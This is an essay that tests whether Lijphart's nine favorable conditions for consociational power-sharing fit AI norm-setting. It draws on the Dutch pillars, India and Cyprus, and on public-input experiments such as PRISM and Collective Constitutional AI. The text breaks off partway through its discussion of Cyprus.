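# Do Lijphart's Favorable Conditions for Power-Sharing Hold for AI Norm-Setting?

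## Consociational democracy, its nine favorable conditions, and AI norm-setting

Consociational democracy, also called power-sharing, is a system in which the leaders of a divided society's main groups govern jointly, regardless of which group did best in the last election. The Dutch-born political scientist Arend Lijphart popularized the term in the late 1960s and kept revising the theory for more than thirty years. He started from a few small European countries, above all the Netherlands, where democracy survived even though Catholics, Protestants and secular groups kept largely to their own schools, parties and newspapers.

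Lijphart calls a society of this kind a plural society, meaning that the lines dividing its groups also divide its parties, associations and media. A segment is a group with its own identity and organizations that takes part in power-sharing as a unit. As Butenschøn explains in *Conflict Management in Plural Societies* (1985), political scientists at the time expected stable democracy where a society's divisions cut across one another, so that opponents on one question were allies on the next, and instability where the divisions coincided, as in plural societies. Lijphart replied that cooperation among leaders can make up for the lack of it among their followers.

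Companies that train AI systems face a somewhat similar problem. The same system answers people who disagree deeply about religion, abortion or the conduct of a war, and somebody has to decide how it answers them. Group leaders could in principle share that decision, as they have shared governments. To judge whether this arrangement would have much chance, we can use Lijphart's list of nine conditions that make power-sharing more likely to arise and last.

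### The four features

Four features define the system. The first, and in Butenschøn's reading the most important, is the grand coalition, in which the leaders of all significant segments take part in governing. Austria's rival camps did this most directly, by sharing a cabinet from 1945 to 1966, but a grand coalition can take other forms. The Dutch relied partly on councils whose influence went well beyond their formal advisory role, and in Lebanon particular religious groups hold the presidency, the prime ministership and the speakership by agreement.

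Proportionality means that segments receive public jobs, seats and money roughly according to their size. Indian cabinets, for example, have given Muslims (about 12 percent of the population when Lijphart wrote) and Sikhs (about 2 percent) ministries roughly in proportion to their numbers. Segmental autonomy lets each group run the affairs that concern it alone. In 1917, for instance, Dutch religious minorities won the right to run their own schools entirely on public money. The mutual veto lets a segment block decisions that affect its vital interests. India's government gave its southern states something close to this in 1965, when it agreed not to make Hindi the only official language without the consent of the main non-Hindi-speaking regions.

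These features can conflict. Separate schools and associations keep the peace partly by keeping people apart, which also hardens the division that made power-sharing necessary. Butenschøn reports that Eric Nordlinger, who otherwise favored such arrangements, left segmental autonomy out of his own model for this sort of reason. Another objection is that power-sharing fixes the groups as they were at the time of the settlement. Lebanon held no official census after 1932 because a count would have shown a Muslim majority and undermined the privileges that Christians held under the settlement. Writing groups into the rules for an AI system would create the same problem, probably sooner, because its users change faster than a country's population.

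Lijphart (1998), in *Consensus and Consensus Democracy*, lists eleven countries that adopted power-sharing, from Canada in 1840 to South Africa in 1994, and observes that most did so amid great tension, with violence under way or in prospect. Only the South Africans drew on an earlier example. The others arrived at the same design without knowing of one another, which Lijphart takes as evidence that it was the rational choice for leaders facing civil strife. If he is right, much of the design's appeal came from the threat of civil strife, and disputes over a chatbot's answers have so far posed no comparable threat.

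### The nine conditions

Lijphart argues that a deeply divided society needs power-sharing to be a stable democracy, though power-sharing doesn't guarantee one. Separately, he argues that nine conditions make leaders more likely to adopt power-sharing and keep it. He treats none of these conditions as necessary or sufficient, and Bogaards (1998), in *The Favourable Factors For Consociational Democracy*, counts them among the most contested parts of the theory.

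Lijphart settled on the list of nine conditions in his 1985 book *Power-Sharing in South Africa*. The most convenient statement of it is in *The Puzzle of Indian Democracy* (Lijphart 1996), which rates India on each condition. The paper argues that India, long an awkward exception to his theory, had been a power-sharing democracy all along.

| Condition | Why it should help | Lijphart's rating of India |
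|---|---|---|
| No majority segment | A segment with more than half the population can rule alone and prefers to | Favorable: Hindus make up about 83 percent but divide by language, caste and sect |
| Rough socioeconomic equality between segments | Bargains don't all turn into fights over who pays whom | Favorable: gaps within groups dwarf the gaps between them |
| Few segments | Each extra party makes negotiation harder | Unfavorable: fourteen major languages |
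| Segments of similar size | Power balances, and no group towers over the rest | Favorable: many minorities, none clearly predominant |
| Small population | Decisions are less complex | Unfavorable, with an argument for the opposite |
| External dangers | A threat from outside promotes unity inside | Favorable: the struggle against British rule, the 1962 war with China |
| Overarching loyalties | Attachment to the whole weakens attachment to the part | Favorable: Indian nationalism |
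| Geographical concentration | Federalism can give each group its own government | Favorable on balance: language groups have territories, religious groups live intermixed |
| A tradition of accommodation | Leaders already know how to compromise and see it as normal | Favorable: the consensus habits of the Congress movement and of village councils |

That makes seven favorable ratings out of nine. Among the other consociational democracies, Lijphart writes, only Switzerland and the Netherlands match it.

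Anyone who applies the list to a new setting will have to make the same sort of judgments that went into India's ratings. India is 83 percent Hindu, yet it passes the first test, having no majority, because Hindus don't act as one political body. That is reasonable, but it means the result depends on what the scorer accepts as a segment. The fifth rating, for size, also depends on judgment. A large population normally counts against a country, and India's was the second largest in the world. But Lijphart finds plausible the political scientist Myron Weiner's argument that in so large a country most conflicts stay local and never reach the central government. Size would then hurt up to a point and help beyond it, and India's score would rise to eight.

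Lijphart's conditions leave the scorer enough room to rate India as arguably favorable on population. He also knew the outcome when he scored India. He had classified the country as nonconsociational in 1977 and semiconsociational in 1979, and he corrected this in the 1996 article. The ratings could still be right, but India's score of seven out of nine is an explanation after the fact, not a successful prediction.

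The conditions also overlap. India's many minorities help it on the first condition (no majority) and the fourth (rough balance) but hurt it on the third (too many negotiating parties). The nine ratings are therefore not nine independent pieces of evidence, because these three all depend on the number and size of the groups.

### How the list changed

Lijphart's early work emphasized the role of leaders. In *Consociational Democracy* (1969), he defined the system as "government by elite cartel", meaning a deliberate arrangement among leaders to stabilize a fragmented country. He treated background conditions as factors that made such an arrangement easier. *Classical Consociational Theory and Recent Consociational Performance* (2019) names two from the theory's formative years: a tradition of accommodation and a "multiple balance of power", meaning a balance among several groups.

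The fuller inventory that Butenschøn compiled from Lijphart, Nordlinger and others gives a fair picture of the field just before the list settled. It has nine entries as well, but they are a different nine:

- a multiple balance of power among the segments
- a small country
- overarching loyalties
- isolation of the segments from one another
- earlier traditions of accommodation among leaders
- a light load on the people who make decisions
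- a stake for every leadership group in keeping the system going
- followers who are politically quiet, or firmly held within their segment's organizations
- an awareness of clear dangers to the system as a whole

About half of the earlier list carries over to Lijphart's final one. The conditions on size, loyalties, traditions and dangers survive more or less intact. He seems to have split the multiple balance of power into three conditions: no majority, few segments, and segments of similar size. Equality between the segments and geographical concentration are new, although the latter may owe something to the older idea of isolation. The 1985 list has no separate conditions for a light load, the leaders' stake in the system or quiet followers. Checking only the nine official conditions would miss quiet followers, which Lijphart still thought mattered. In 1996 he attributed the weakening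 of Indian power-sharing since the late 1960s to once-quiet groups that had begun to press their leaders for decisive action.

In 1974 the political scientist Hans Daalder objected that Lijphart had ignored how long the Dutch and the Swiss had been settling matters by compromise before they had mass democracy. Daalder traced the Dutch habit back to the sixteenth century. He argued that it had kept the country's divisions from ever becoming dangerous, so the Dutch settlement of 1917 had not saved the country from breakdown. Lijphart included this history of compromise as one more favorable condition in his 1977 book, *Democracy in Plural Societies*, writing that simple majority rule never had much appeal where power had long been dispersed. He went no further because he wanted to persuade the leaders of other divided countries, and a theory in which only old habits of compromise produce new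 ones would have offered them nothing.

Ian Lustick, a political scientist and one of the theory's fiercest critics, mocked the changes, counting five conditions dropped and "three or four" added by 1977, for a total of six or seven. Lijphart (2002), in *The Evolution of Consociational Theory and Consociational Practices, 1965-2000*, replied that the final list dates from 1985, has nine numbered entries, and had not changed since. Lijphart has the stronger case on the count, but a version of Lustick's complaint still has some force. Lijphart built the list from cases and from critics' comments on those cases, so its fit with the Netherlands or Switzerland is a weak test of it.

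In 1990 Lijphart ranked the conditions, putting the absence of a majority segment and rough socioeconomic equality first and giving the other seven somewhat less weight. He argues that a solid majority can win every vote, so it sees sharing power as a pure loss. He holds this mainly responsible for the collapse of power-sharing in Cyprus in 1963, three years after it began. Lustick had pointed out that a divided country can also be stable because one group dominates the rest, which he called control, and Lijphart accepted this as a real alternative wherever a cohesive majority holds the government firmly. Protestants in Northern Ireland kept the peace that way for four decades, until civil conflict broke out in the late 1960s. Lijphart doubts that control lasts or deserves to be called democratic, but a majority that can keep order this way has little reason to make concessions.

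Lijphart argues the case for equality less fully. In the India article, he names large economic differences between groups as the second major factor and cites Indian figures, but he doesn't explain how inequality undermines power-sharing. It probably does so because poor segments want the common government to redistribute wealth and rich ones don't, and every other issue then becomes a proxy for that dispute. He also takes India and Malaysia to suggest that a group's weakness in one sphere can offset its strength in another. In Malaysia, the Chinese were dominant economically and the Malays politically, and power-sharing survived apart from a breakdown between 1969 and 1971.

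In an endnote to his 2002 essay, Lijphart suggests that the absence of claims to special rights by a country's original people might be a tenth favorable condition. On a visit to New Zealand in 1998, he had watched heated arguments over such claims by the Maori. New Zealand is not a plural society in his sense, but Malaysia and Fiji are, and they have the same kind of dispute. These claims make a power-sharing settlement much harder to reach. The same reasoning applies fairly well to AI. A faith might accept an equal say over most of a system's behavior but insist that it alone decide how the system treats its scripture. Bargaining over shares of influence doesn't help there, because the faith refuses to share that decision at all.

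### What AI norm-setting decides, and who does it

AI norm-setting means deciding how an AI system behaves by default, what it refuses to do, and what its users may change. The developer, the company or public body that trains the system, has the final say over all three.

Two documents show what this involves in practice. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times since. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its document a constitution and published a long new version in January 2026. OpenAI's reads more like a rulebook with worked examples, while much of Anthropic's is devoted to giving Claude reasons. Both set some fixed limits that no customer can lift, such as the ban on helping with weapons of mass destruction, and treat most other behavior as a default. A business that builds a product on the model can change many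 of the defaults within bounds that the developer sets, and the product's users can change some of what is left.

Company staff write both Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. The philosopher Amanda Askell led the work on the constitution, and Anthropic asked outside experts for comments. OpenAI has surveyed members of the public about how its models should behave and changed parts of the Model Spec as a result. In these consultations, the company chooses whom to ask and which suggestions to keep.

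Suppose somebody asks one of these systems whether abortion is wrong. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models by default to present the main positions on such moral questions fairly and not to take a side. Anthropic asks Claude to act roughly as a professional who deals with the public would, by giving a balanced account, making the best case for a view when asked, and keeping its own opinion on such subjects to itself. A business can change this behavior if, for example, it runs a debate practice site and wants one side argued as hard as possible.

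Many people will find the default sensible, but it is still a decision with winners and losers. A believer who holds that the matter is settled will think a balanced survey of opinions is wrong on the main point, because it treats the matter as open. Someone who regards access to abortion as a basic right can object for the same reason from the other side. More careful wording won't remove the disagreement, because both object to the even-handedness itself.

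Lijphart's four features suggest how groups might, hypothetically, share such a decision. In a grand coalition, representatives of the main groups would settle the default together. Proportionality could govern who sits on the panel, or who rates the sample answers that the developer uses in training. Segmental autonomy would give each group its own setting for its own members, within common limits, so a Catholic school's assistant could answer as a Catholic teacher would. A veto would let a group stop a change that affected something vital to it. Autonomy comes closest to what businesses can already do with adjustable defaults, but today the customer asks for a setting and the developer grants it, whereas Lijphart's segments hold their autonomy as part of a bargain that the other side can't revise alone.

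*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) examines one possible reason to treat a company's product settings democratically, which is that an AI system's "normative constraints" can coerce people. Proponents of this argument have to establish four propositions, the first being that such coercion is possible. Much depends on whether people can switch to another system. If one system becomes the standard for some purpose, by law or in practice, people depend on it and its norms bind them. Keeping any one system from becoming the standard would remove the coercion without voting or bargaining. For at least some applications, the paper favors a mixture of expert judgment and targeted public participation, with safeguards against monopoly and against AI systems that are all aligned in the same way. Power-sharing among organized groups would be a different remedy.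 Letting people switch systems is an alternative to it that Lijphart's countries mostly lacked, since Dutch Catholics, for example, had no other Dutch state to move to.

### The nearest published proposal

Some papers on AI cite Lijphart, though a citation doesn't show that a paper applies his theory. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) lists *Democracy in Plural Societies* in its bibliography. *Democracy-in-Silico* (2025), which is about designing institutions for AI-governed polities, cites his later book *Patterns of Democracy*. That book is about consensus democracy, a related concept that he carefully distinguished from consociational democracy.

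The closest thing to a consociational proposal is Mei and Broyde's *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025), which argues that governing AI is a question of constitutional authority. Algorithms help to allocate welfare, process immigration claims, assess criminal risk and regulate access to housing. Mei and Broyde consider these acts of governing, and argue that neither the European Union's rights-based regulation nor the American patchwork of state laws explains who authorized them.

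Their remedy has three parts, which they take from early modern Reformed (Calvinist) political thought. Under covenant, the people must authorize, through representative institutions, any algorithm that exercises public power. Consociation gives bodies such as tribal governments and tenant councils the standing to accept or reject algorithmic tools within their domains, and lets local jurisdictions decline federal funding conditions that would push such tools on them. Resistance protects individuals who refuse to submit to a system that imposes moral assumptions while appearing neutral. A credible threat of interference is enough to trigger this protection.

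Mei and Broyde's use of "consociation" and Lijphart's both go back to the German jurist Johannes Althusius, who used the Latin *consociatio* as a political term in 1603. Lijphart revived the word partly because nobody else was using it, so readers would have to attend to his definition. Mei and Broyde mention both men in a note but build on the older tradition. They write mainly about governments that use algorithms on people, and what would make that lawful under American constitutional principles. Their analysis largely doesn't cover a company deciding how its assistant should discuss abortion with users in a hundred countries. Lijphart's conditions concern whether rival leaders are likely to cooperate and keep cooperating. An arrangement can be legitimate on paper and still have poor prospects of sustaining that cooperation.

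No published work seems to have applied the nine conditions to AI norm-setting, so there is no earlier result to check this application against.

### The order of the test

Some of the conditions can be assessed only after others, which determines most of the order of the test. It starts with whether the users of AI systems form segments, meaning groups with their own organizations, or only categories that a pollster could draw. Without segments, most of the conditions don't apply, since there can be no majority segment and no segment sizes to compare. If there are segments, the next step is to establish their number and relative sizes, which covers three of the nine conditions, including one of the two that Lijphart ranks highest.

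Lijphart's list of favorable conditions leaves out leaders because his definition of consociational democracy already requires them. A grand coalition needs people who can negotiate for a segment and get its members to accept the result. Another condition is a tradition of accommodation. AI norm-setting is only a few years old, so any such tradition would have to come from the groups' dealings with one another elsewhere, such as in interfaith bodies or over school curricula.

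Shared loyalties and external dangers come next, followed by equality and population size. Geographical concentration needs less attention for AI than it would in a country. It helps in a country because a group with its own territory can have its own government. A developer can give a group its own rules by account or by product, wherever its members live, provided it can tell them apart from everyone else, which again depends on whether the segments can be identified.

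The two remaining steps are to examine the developer's final say, which Lijphart's list does not cover, and to weigh the separate findings against one another, giving more weight to the two conditions he put first.

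## Deciding whether AI users form segments

In 1981, after the Swiss political scientist Jürg Steiner had challenged him on the point, Lijphart set out four tests for whether a society is plural. The first two are whether an observer can identify the segments exactly and whether the observer can state the size of each. The third is whether political, social and economic organizations divide along the same lines as the segments, and the fourth is whether each segment's party wins about the same share of the vote from one election to the next.

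These tests are rough. Critics complained that nobody had properly measured the theory's main concepts, and in 2002 Lijphart largely agreed. After years of trying to do better, he could still only sort societies into plural, semi-plural and non-plural. Some tests are also much easier to pass than others. Left-handed people pass the first two, since anyone can identify and count them, but they have no newspapers or party of their own. A survey of AI users can produce any number of groups like that, so the last two tests matter most.

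### The Dutch pillars

The Netherlands is the natural place to try the tests because Lijphart first built his theory on it. The Dutch called their segments *zuilen*, or pillars. Van Waarden (2002), in *Dutch Consociationalism and Corporatism*, describes a pillar as a system of linked associations whose members had little or no contact with the associations of other pillars. Wille, in *The changing face of Dutch politics*, reports that until the 1960s children rarely had friends of another religion, few people married outside their own group, and most met members of other pillars only at work or during military service.

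From the account in Koole and Daalder (2002), *The Consociational Democracy Model and The Netherlands*, the main organizations around 1960 looked roughly like this:

| Pillar | Schools | Newspaper | Trade union | Party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic | Catholic | *De Volkskrant*, owned by the Catholic union | Catholic | Catholic People's Party |
| Protestant, mainly Calvinist | Protestant | *Trouw* | Protestant | Anti-Revolutionary Party, Christian Historical Union |
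| Socialist | Neutral state schools | *Het Vrije Volk*, owned by the party and the union | Socialist | Labour Party |
| Liberal | Neutral state schools | A "neutral" press without formal ties | No formal ties | The Liberal party, VVD |

The Catholics come closest to passing all four tests. They had a full set of organizations, and the great majority voted for the Catholic party. The Protestants do nearly as well, although the Anti-Revolutionary Party fell from 16.4 percent of the vote in 1937 to 8.7 percent in 1963, when the pillars were supposedly at their height. The Socialists are a doubtful case. Around 1960 their newspaper had the largest circulation in the country, but their children went to state schools, and many Socialists belonged to the Dutch Reformed Church alongside people who voted for other parties.

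The Dutch Liberals don't qualify as a segment. Koole and Daalder call a Liberal pillar a contradiction in terms, and Andeweg, in *Consociationalism in the Low Countries*, treats the Liberals as a residual category for people who didn't fit into the other three pillars. Lijphart's model case, the Netherlands, therefore had two solid segments, one loose one and a remainder. The monarchy, courts, police, army, civil service and usually the workplace also stayed outside the pillars.

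This sets a lower standard for AI than the four tests do as written. A user base could have some well-organized groups and many people who belong to none, and still resemble the Netherlands of 1960.

### Territory and isolation

The Dutch case largely answers the objection that AI users are too geographically scattered to form segments. Ellemers (1984), in *Pillarization as a Process of Modernization*, points out that none of the main Dutch groups had a territory to itself. Catholics dominated the southern provinces, but about half of them lived elsewhere in the country. Calvinists were concentrated in a "Bible belt" running from the southwest to the east, though many lived outside it. These groups were segments because of their organizations, which worked the same way in Amsterdam as in a southern village.

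Territory does make self-government easier, and it removes the need to ask people which group they belong to, because their address determines this. The drawback, as in Belgium, is that a group can feel like a majority in its own region. The Catholic pillar was strongest in Flanders and the Socialist one in Wallonia, which Andeweg thinks helps explain why Belgian parties were more tempted than Dutch ones to govern without their rivals. In 1950 the Belgian government held a referendum on the return of King Leopold III, whom many accused of getting too close to the German occupiers. He won nationally but lost in Wallonia and Brussels. Three people died in the violence that followed, and he had to give up the throne in 1951.

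Isolation is separate from territory, though the two often go together. The Dutch kept their segments apart with separate schools and clubs. An AI system makes one kind of isolation very easy, since two neighbors can ask the same assistant the same question about abortion and get different answers without ever knowing it. But a Dutch Catholic was separated from Socialists and surrounded by other Catholics, while a person alone with an assistant is separated from everyone, including fellow believers. That may prevent friction, but it does nothing to hold a group together.

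Isolation wasn't complete in the Netherlands either, because the country's two main divisions, religion and class, cut across each other. Lijphart wrote that they crossed at very nearly a right angle. The Catholic pillar included both workers and employers, so it had to settle their disputes internally. Andeweg, following the Belgian sociologist Luc Huyse, adds that organizations faced the same pressure. The Socialists had reason to side with the Christian unions on wages, and with the Liberals on the place of the church, even though the Liberals opposed them on wages. Because a rival on one issue could be an ally on another, organizations had reason not to treat any rival as a permanent enemy.

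Wolff and Cordell argue in *Power sharing* that successful power-sharing requires both segments that are mostly isolated from one another and some divisions that cut across them. They note that power-sharing failed in Cyprus and Lebanon, and nearly failed in Belgium, after each society had polarized around a single division.

AI users probably have many cross-cutting divisions. A conservative church and a secular child-protection charity might both want strict limits on sexual content but disagree about what the assistant should tell a teenager about contraception. Such divisions would make bargaining easier if segments existed, but they also make segments less likely to form, because people whose allies change from question to question have little reason to let one group represent them on every question.

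### What happened when membership loosened

Fluid membership is a more serious objection than the lack of territory, and the Dutch pillars are useful evidence here too, because they fell apart so quickly. The Catholic People's Party fell from its best result, 31.9 percent of the vote in 1963, to 17.7 percent in 1972. Its membership dropped from almost 400,000 in 1960 to fewer than 100,000 ten years later. *De Volkskrant* stopped calling itself Catholic in 1966, the Catholic union merged with the Socialist one in 1976, and the Catholic party merged with the two Protestant parties in 1980. In *Deconfessionalisation in the Netherlands, 1964-1992*, Lammers (1996) used 1,098 national surveys to trace how much a person's denomination influenced the choice of a religious party. That influence declined over the period, most steeply in the 1960s and 1970s.

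Daalder (1996), in *The Netherlands*, gives three causes of the pillars' decline. First, religious leaders began to disagree among themselves about worldly problems. Second, the public secularized within about a generation. Third, each pillar had built its own hospitals, welfare agencies and unions, and as these became more professional, their staff found that they had more in common with their counterparts in other pillars than with the rest of their own. Daalder sees this as self-destructive, since the pillars' success at building organizations created interests that cut across them.

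De Graaf and Jansen, in *The Netherlands*, distinguish two ways a group can weaken. It can shrink, as the Dutch churches did when membership fell from 58 percent of the population in 1979 to 34 percent in 2010, or its boundary can blur, so that members think and vote more like everyone else. Power-sharing can cope with shrinkage by giving the group fewer seats. Blurring is worse, because the group's representatives no longer stand for anything its nominal members distinctively want. According to *The political evolution of class and religion*, which covers Dutch elections from 1971 to 2006, the political boundary between believers and others faded largely because ties to religious life weakened.

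Blurring also makes the second test harder to apply. Wille, using official statistics, puts Catholics at 27 percent of the Dutch population in 2010, but the figure is 16 percent in the survey that De Graaf and Jansen use. The two surveys probably used different questions about membership. By 2010, many people who had been baptized Catholic hadn't been to Mass in twenty years, and their answers could depend on the wording.

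The pillars lasted longer in Belgium because people had practical reasons to stay. Belgian unions pay out unemployment benefits, and health insurance funds linked to the pillars reimburse medical costs. Union membership in Belgium rose from 42.3 percent of the workforce in 1970 to 59.8 percent in 1995, while in the Netherlands it fell from 36 percent to 23 percent over about the same period. A church or union that ran a good assistant for its members might keep them in the same way. Its leaders would have to be careful about claiming to speak for those members, since someone who joined for the reimbursements or the software hasn't endorsed the doctrine by doing so.

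Religion continued to predict Dutch votes after the pillars had gone. De Graaf and Jansen stress that religious people are still far more likely to choose a religious party than any other. Education now predicts votes too, with graduates leaning toward the Greens and the social liberals of D66, and people with less schooling toward the populist right. Wille regards this as a new political divide. It is weaker than the religious divide by Lijphart's tests, because graduates have no unions or broadcasting associations of their own. A developer that studied its users would probably find similar divisions that are clear in the data but have little organization behind them.

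### Running the tests on AI users

The first test is hard to apply to a general-purpose assistant with users in a hundred countries, because those users could be divided into segments in too many ways. They differ by religion, nationality, language, politics and profession, and none of these is obviously the division that matters. A Catholic nurse in Manila may care about her profession's rules when she asks about a drug dose, and about her faith when her daughter asks about contraception.

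Language is the most promising basis for dividing AI users into segments. The system can detect it, and Lijphart found that power-sharing lasted longer in Belgium and Switzerland, where the main divisions were linguistic, than in countries divided by religion or ideology. But those language groups each lived within one state and had their own parties and schools. Spanish speakers in Madrid, Lima and Los Angeles share a language but little else that would make them act as a unit.

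The second test is no easier. A developer can count accounts and usually tell a user's language and approximate country. It doesn't know the user's religion or politics unless it asks, and many people would resent the question. Figures for the general population are a poor substitute because AI users are not a representative sample.

On the third test, churches, parties and medical associations have members and often have opinions about AI, but they don't divide people by which AI systems they use. Catholics and atheists mostly use the same few assistants, whereas the Dutch segments of 1950 read different newspapers. There are small exceptions, such as Magisterium AI, an assistant that answers from Catholic documents, but a Catholic who uses it can use ChatGPT for everything else.

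The fourth test has no direct equivalent, because nobody holds elections over an assistant's behavior. A fair substitute would be to ask the same people the same questions about AI a year or two apart and see whether the same groups reappear. Until someone does this on a large scale, no one can know whether disagreements about AI are as stable as Dutch voting was in 1950 or as volatile as it had become by 1994, when the Christian Democrats lost almost 40 percent of their voters in one election.

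On present evidence, the users of a global assistant do not form segments. The strongest objection is that the Dutch pillars were also still forming when power-sharing began. Koole and Daalder argue that the segmentation was as much a consequence of the 1917 settlement as a cause of it. Ellemers describes how groups set up new organizations whenever a field of activity grew in importance, especially if subsidies were available. If a developer gave recognized groups a real say over the settings for their members, groups would have a reason to enroll members and appoint people to deal with the developer.

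That could well happen, so the lack of organizations does not permanently rule out segments. But by the late nineteenth century, Dutch Catholics and Protestants both had elaborate, recently reorganized churches, and their unions and broadcasters grew out of these. A religious community today could also build on its existing institutions. AI users as such have nothing comparable, so any segments would have to come from outside, and most users might belong to none of them.

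### Does membership predict what people want from AI?

Even well-organized groups would have little to bargain over if their members wanted the same things from AI as everyone else. The evidence on whether they do comes mainly from datasets that pair people's reactions to AI answers with facts about those people.

The best-known early study is PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples meant to match the British and American populations. Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI. They then talked with language models, sometimes about values or controversial subjects, and scored competing answers. This produced 8,011 conversations with 21 models, all since replaced by newer systems. The groups differed in which subjects they raised, and the models' ranking changed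 depending on who rated them, so it matters whom a developer asks. PRISM is less informative about segments, since the conversations were in English and the participants were paid members of an online panel who answered as individuals.

A real difference between groups can still be far too small to make them segments. Suppose that two groups of equal size are choosing between two defaults, and 60 percent of one group prefers the first default against 40 percent of the other. If you guessed each person's preference from their group alone, you would be wrong 40 percent of the time, and membership accounts for only 4 percent of the variation in preferences. (The overall variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the variance between the group averages is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.) With a split of 95 to 5, membership would account for 81 percent. The voting of Dutch Catholics in 1950 was much nearer to the second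 case. Readers of studies of group differences in AI preferences should look for the share of variation that membership accounts for, because a large enough sample will make even a trivial gap statistically significant.

A study can also make the opposite mistake and miss differences between users because the answers it offers are too similar. In a 2025 study led from Meta, Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries (the United States, Brazil, France, Italy and India) with the answers of 21 leading models. The people's preferences varied much more than the models' answers. If all the answers on offer lean the same way, a traditional believer and a secular liberal may well pick the same one, and a researcher will record agreement that isn't there. The team therefore prompted models to produce more varied answers and used these to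 collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons from the same five countries.

This makes older findings of broad agreement about AI behavior less convincing, but it doesn't show that the disagreements divide people by group. People in one country may differ from one another more than the average Indian differs from the average Italian. Neither project was designed to record whether a person's church or union influenced the choice, or whether the person would choose the same way a year later. Both projects are good evidence that people want different things, but only indirect evidence about whether an organized group could speak for them.

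### Grouping people by their votes

Another approach is to ignore identity and look for groups in people's opinions. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, tried this in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI*, by Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues (2024), describes the experiment. About 1,000 American adults, selected to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region, voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave. They could agree, disagree or pass, and could add their own statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, so each person saw only a small share of the statements.

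The voting ran on Polis, an open-source program for large online consultations. Polis puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and fills in missing votes with averages. It then reduces the table to the two dimensions along which people differ most, placing each participant on a map. A clustering program divides the map into groups of people who voted alike, choosing the number of groups that separates them most cleanly. Here it found two groups, which agreed on most statements but disagreed on some, including whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights.

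The organizers wanted statements that both groups supported, and Polis has a score for this. For each group, Polis divides the number of people who agreed plus one by the number who voted plus two, then multiplies the results. If two groups of 100 people vote, a statement with 95 supporters in the first group and 35 in the second scores 96/102 × 36/102, or about 0.33. A statement with 65 supporters in each group scores 66/102 × 66/102, or about 0.42, so it ranks higher even though both statements have the same total support.

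Multiplication lets either group block a statement by rejecting it, however small the group is. This is close to Lijphart's mutual veto, but neither group has to appoint a representative to use it.

The organizers turned the high-scoring statements into a set of principles and trained a model on them. About half of the principles overlapped with the ones Anthropic was using at the time. The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness. The experiment is the clearest case so far of a developer training a model on principles that members of the public wrote and voted on.

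Still, the two clusters were not segments. They pass Lijphart's first two tests better than any real community does, because the software assigns every participant to a group and can count the members exactly. They fail the third completely, because no one had chosen to join a cluster, and the members had no association or newspaper in common and no way of finding one another. The fourth test is whether the clusters would last, which one round of voting can't show. The clusters also depended on which statements were in the pool. More statements about religion and fewer about individual rights might have grouped people differently.

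A defender of the method can reply that all this is an advantage, because it makes sense to group people by how they think an AI system should behave when that is the question being decided. A Catholic who disagrees with her bishops about contraception is grouped with people she agrees with, and doesn't have to accept a deal the bishops made in her name. Nobody writes a list of official groups into the rules and then defends it for decades, as Lebanon did. Lijphart had some sympathy with this argument. In a 1995 essay on self-determination and pre-determination in power-sharing, he argued that groups should preferably define themselves, for instance through proportional elections in which any set of voters can form a party, and that constitutions should avoid naming them in advance.

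Lijphart's self-defined groups were still parties, with candidates and voters who had chosen them. An opinion cluster can't choose anything, because nobody represents it. If the developer later wants to drop a principle that one cluster cared about, nobody will notice on its behalf, and nobody can offer a trade, such as giving way on politics in return for something on medical advice. Opinion clusters are probably better than inherited identities for finding wording that people with opposed views can both accept. But power-sharing also needs groups that can make a bargain and hold the other side to it. To do that, the clusters would need members and spokesmen, which would make them more like parties.

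## Counting the segments and testing the balance between them

If groups of AI users did organize and become segments, we would then need to establish how many there are and how large they are. Three of Lijphart's conditions are that no segment has a majority, that the segments are similar in size, and that there are few of them. A society can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Twenty groups with 5 percent of the population each are equal in size, and none has a majority, but that many parties would make negotiation harder. Daalder (2011), in *State formation, parties and democracy*, distinguishes four situations: a group that could win a majority by itself, two evenly matched camps, three or more segments that balance one another, and a large number of distinct groups.

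### Why two segments are worse than three or four

Unlike a majority segment, a segment with 45 percent needs a partner, but if the others are small, it can choose whichever one asks for least. When three segments have about a third each, none has this advantage, and the one left out this year may be needed as a partner next year.

Lijphart thought three or four segments ideal. Every extra party makes negotiation harder, but he argued in 1977 that having two segments "entails either a hegemony or a precarious balance", as quoted in Shane Cobb's dissertation *Consociational Democracy* (1989). If one segment is clearly larger, it has a majority. If the two are nearly equal, a small shift in births or votes could give either a majority, so each has reason to treat the other's gain as its own loss.

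Austria is the obvious exception, as Cobb notes. Its Socialists and Catholic conservatives fought a civil war, then little more than a decade later began 21 years of governing together. Belgium has also shared power between two main language groups since 1970. Dutch speakers clearly outnumber French speakers, but Belgium requires equal numbers of ministers from each group. Power-sharing between two segments can therefore work, though the smaller one may need more than its proportional share. The Polis vote on Anthropic's principles produced two clusters. If those clusters ever became segments, they would start with the two-segment arrangement that Lijphart thought precarious.

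### Cyprus from 1960 to 1963

Cyprus is the standard example of power-sharing between a large majority and a small minority. At independence in 1960, about 77 percent of its people were Greek Cypriots and 18 percent were Turkish Cypriots. Britain, Greece and Turkey had agreed on the main terms of the constitution the year before. The president was a Greek Cypriot and the vice-president a Turkish Cypriot, and either could veto decisions on foreign affairs, defense and security. The constitution guaranteed Turkish Cypriots three of the ten ministries, 15 of the 50 seats in parliament and 30 percent of civil service jobs.

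Tax laws needed a separate majority among each community's representatives. If everyone voted, eight Turkish Cypriots could block a tax that the other 42 members supported. In 1961 they used this power to press the government to fill the 30 percent of civil service jobs promised to Turkish Cypriots, which left the government without proper tax laws. The vice-president also vetoed a plan for an army with mixed units.

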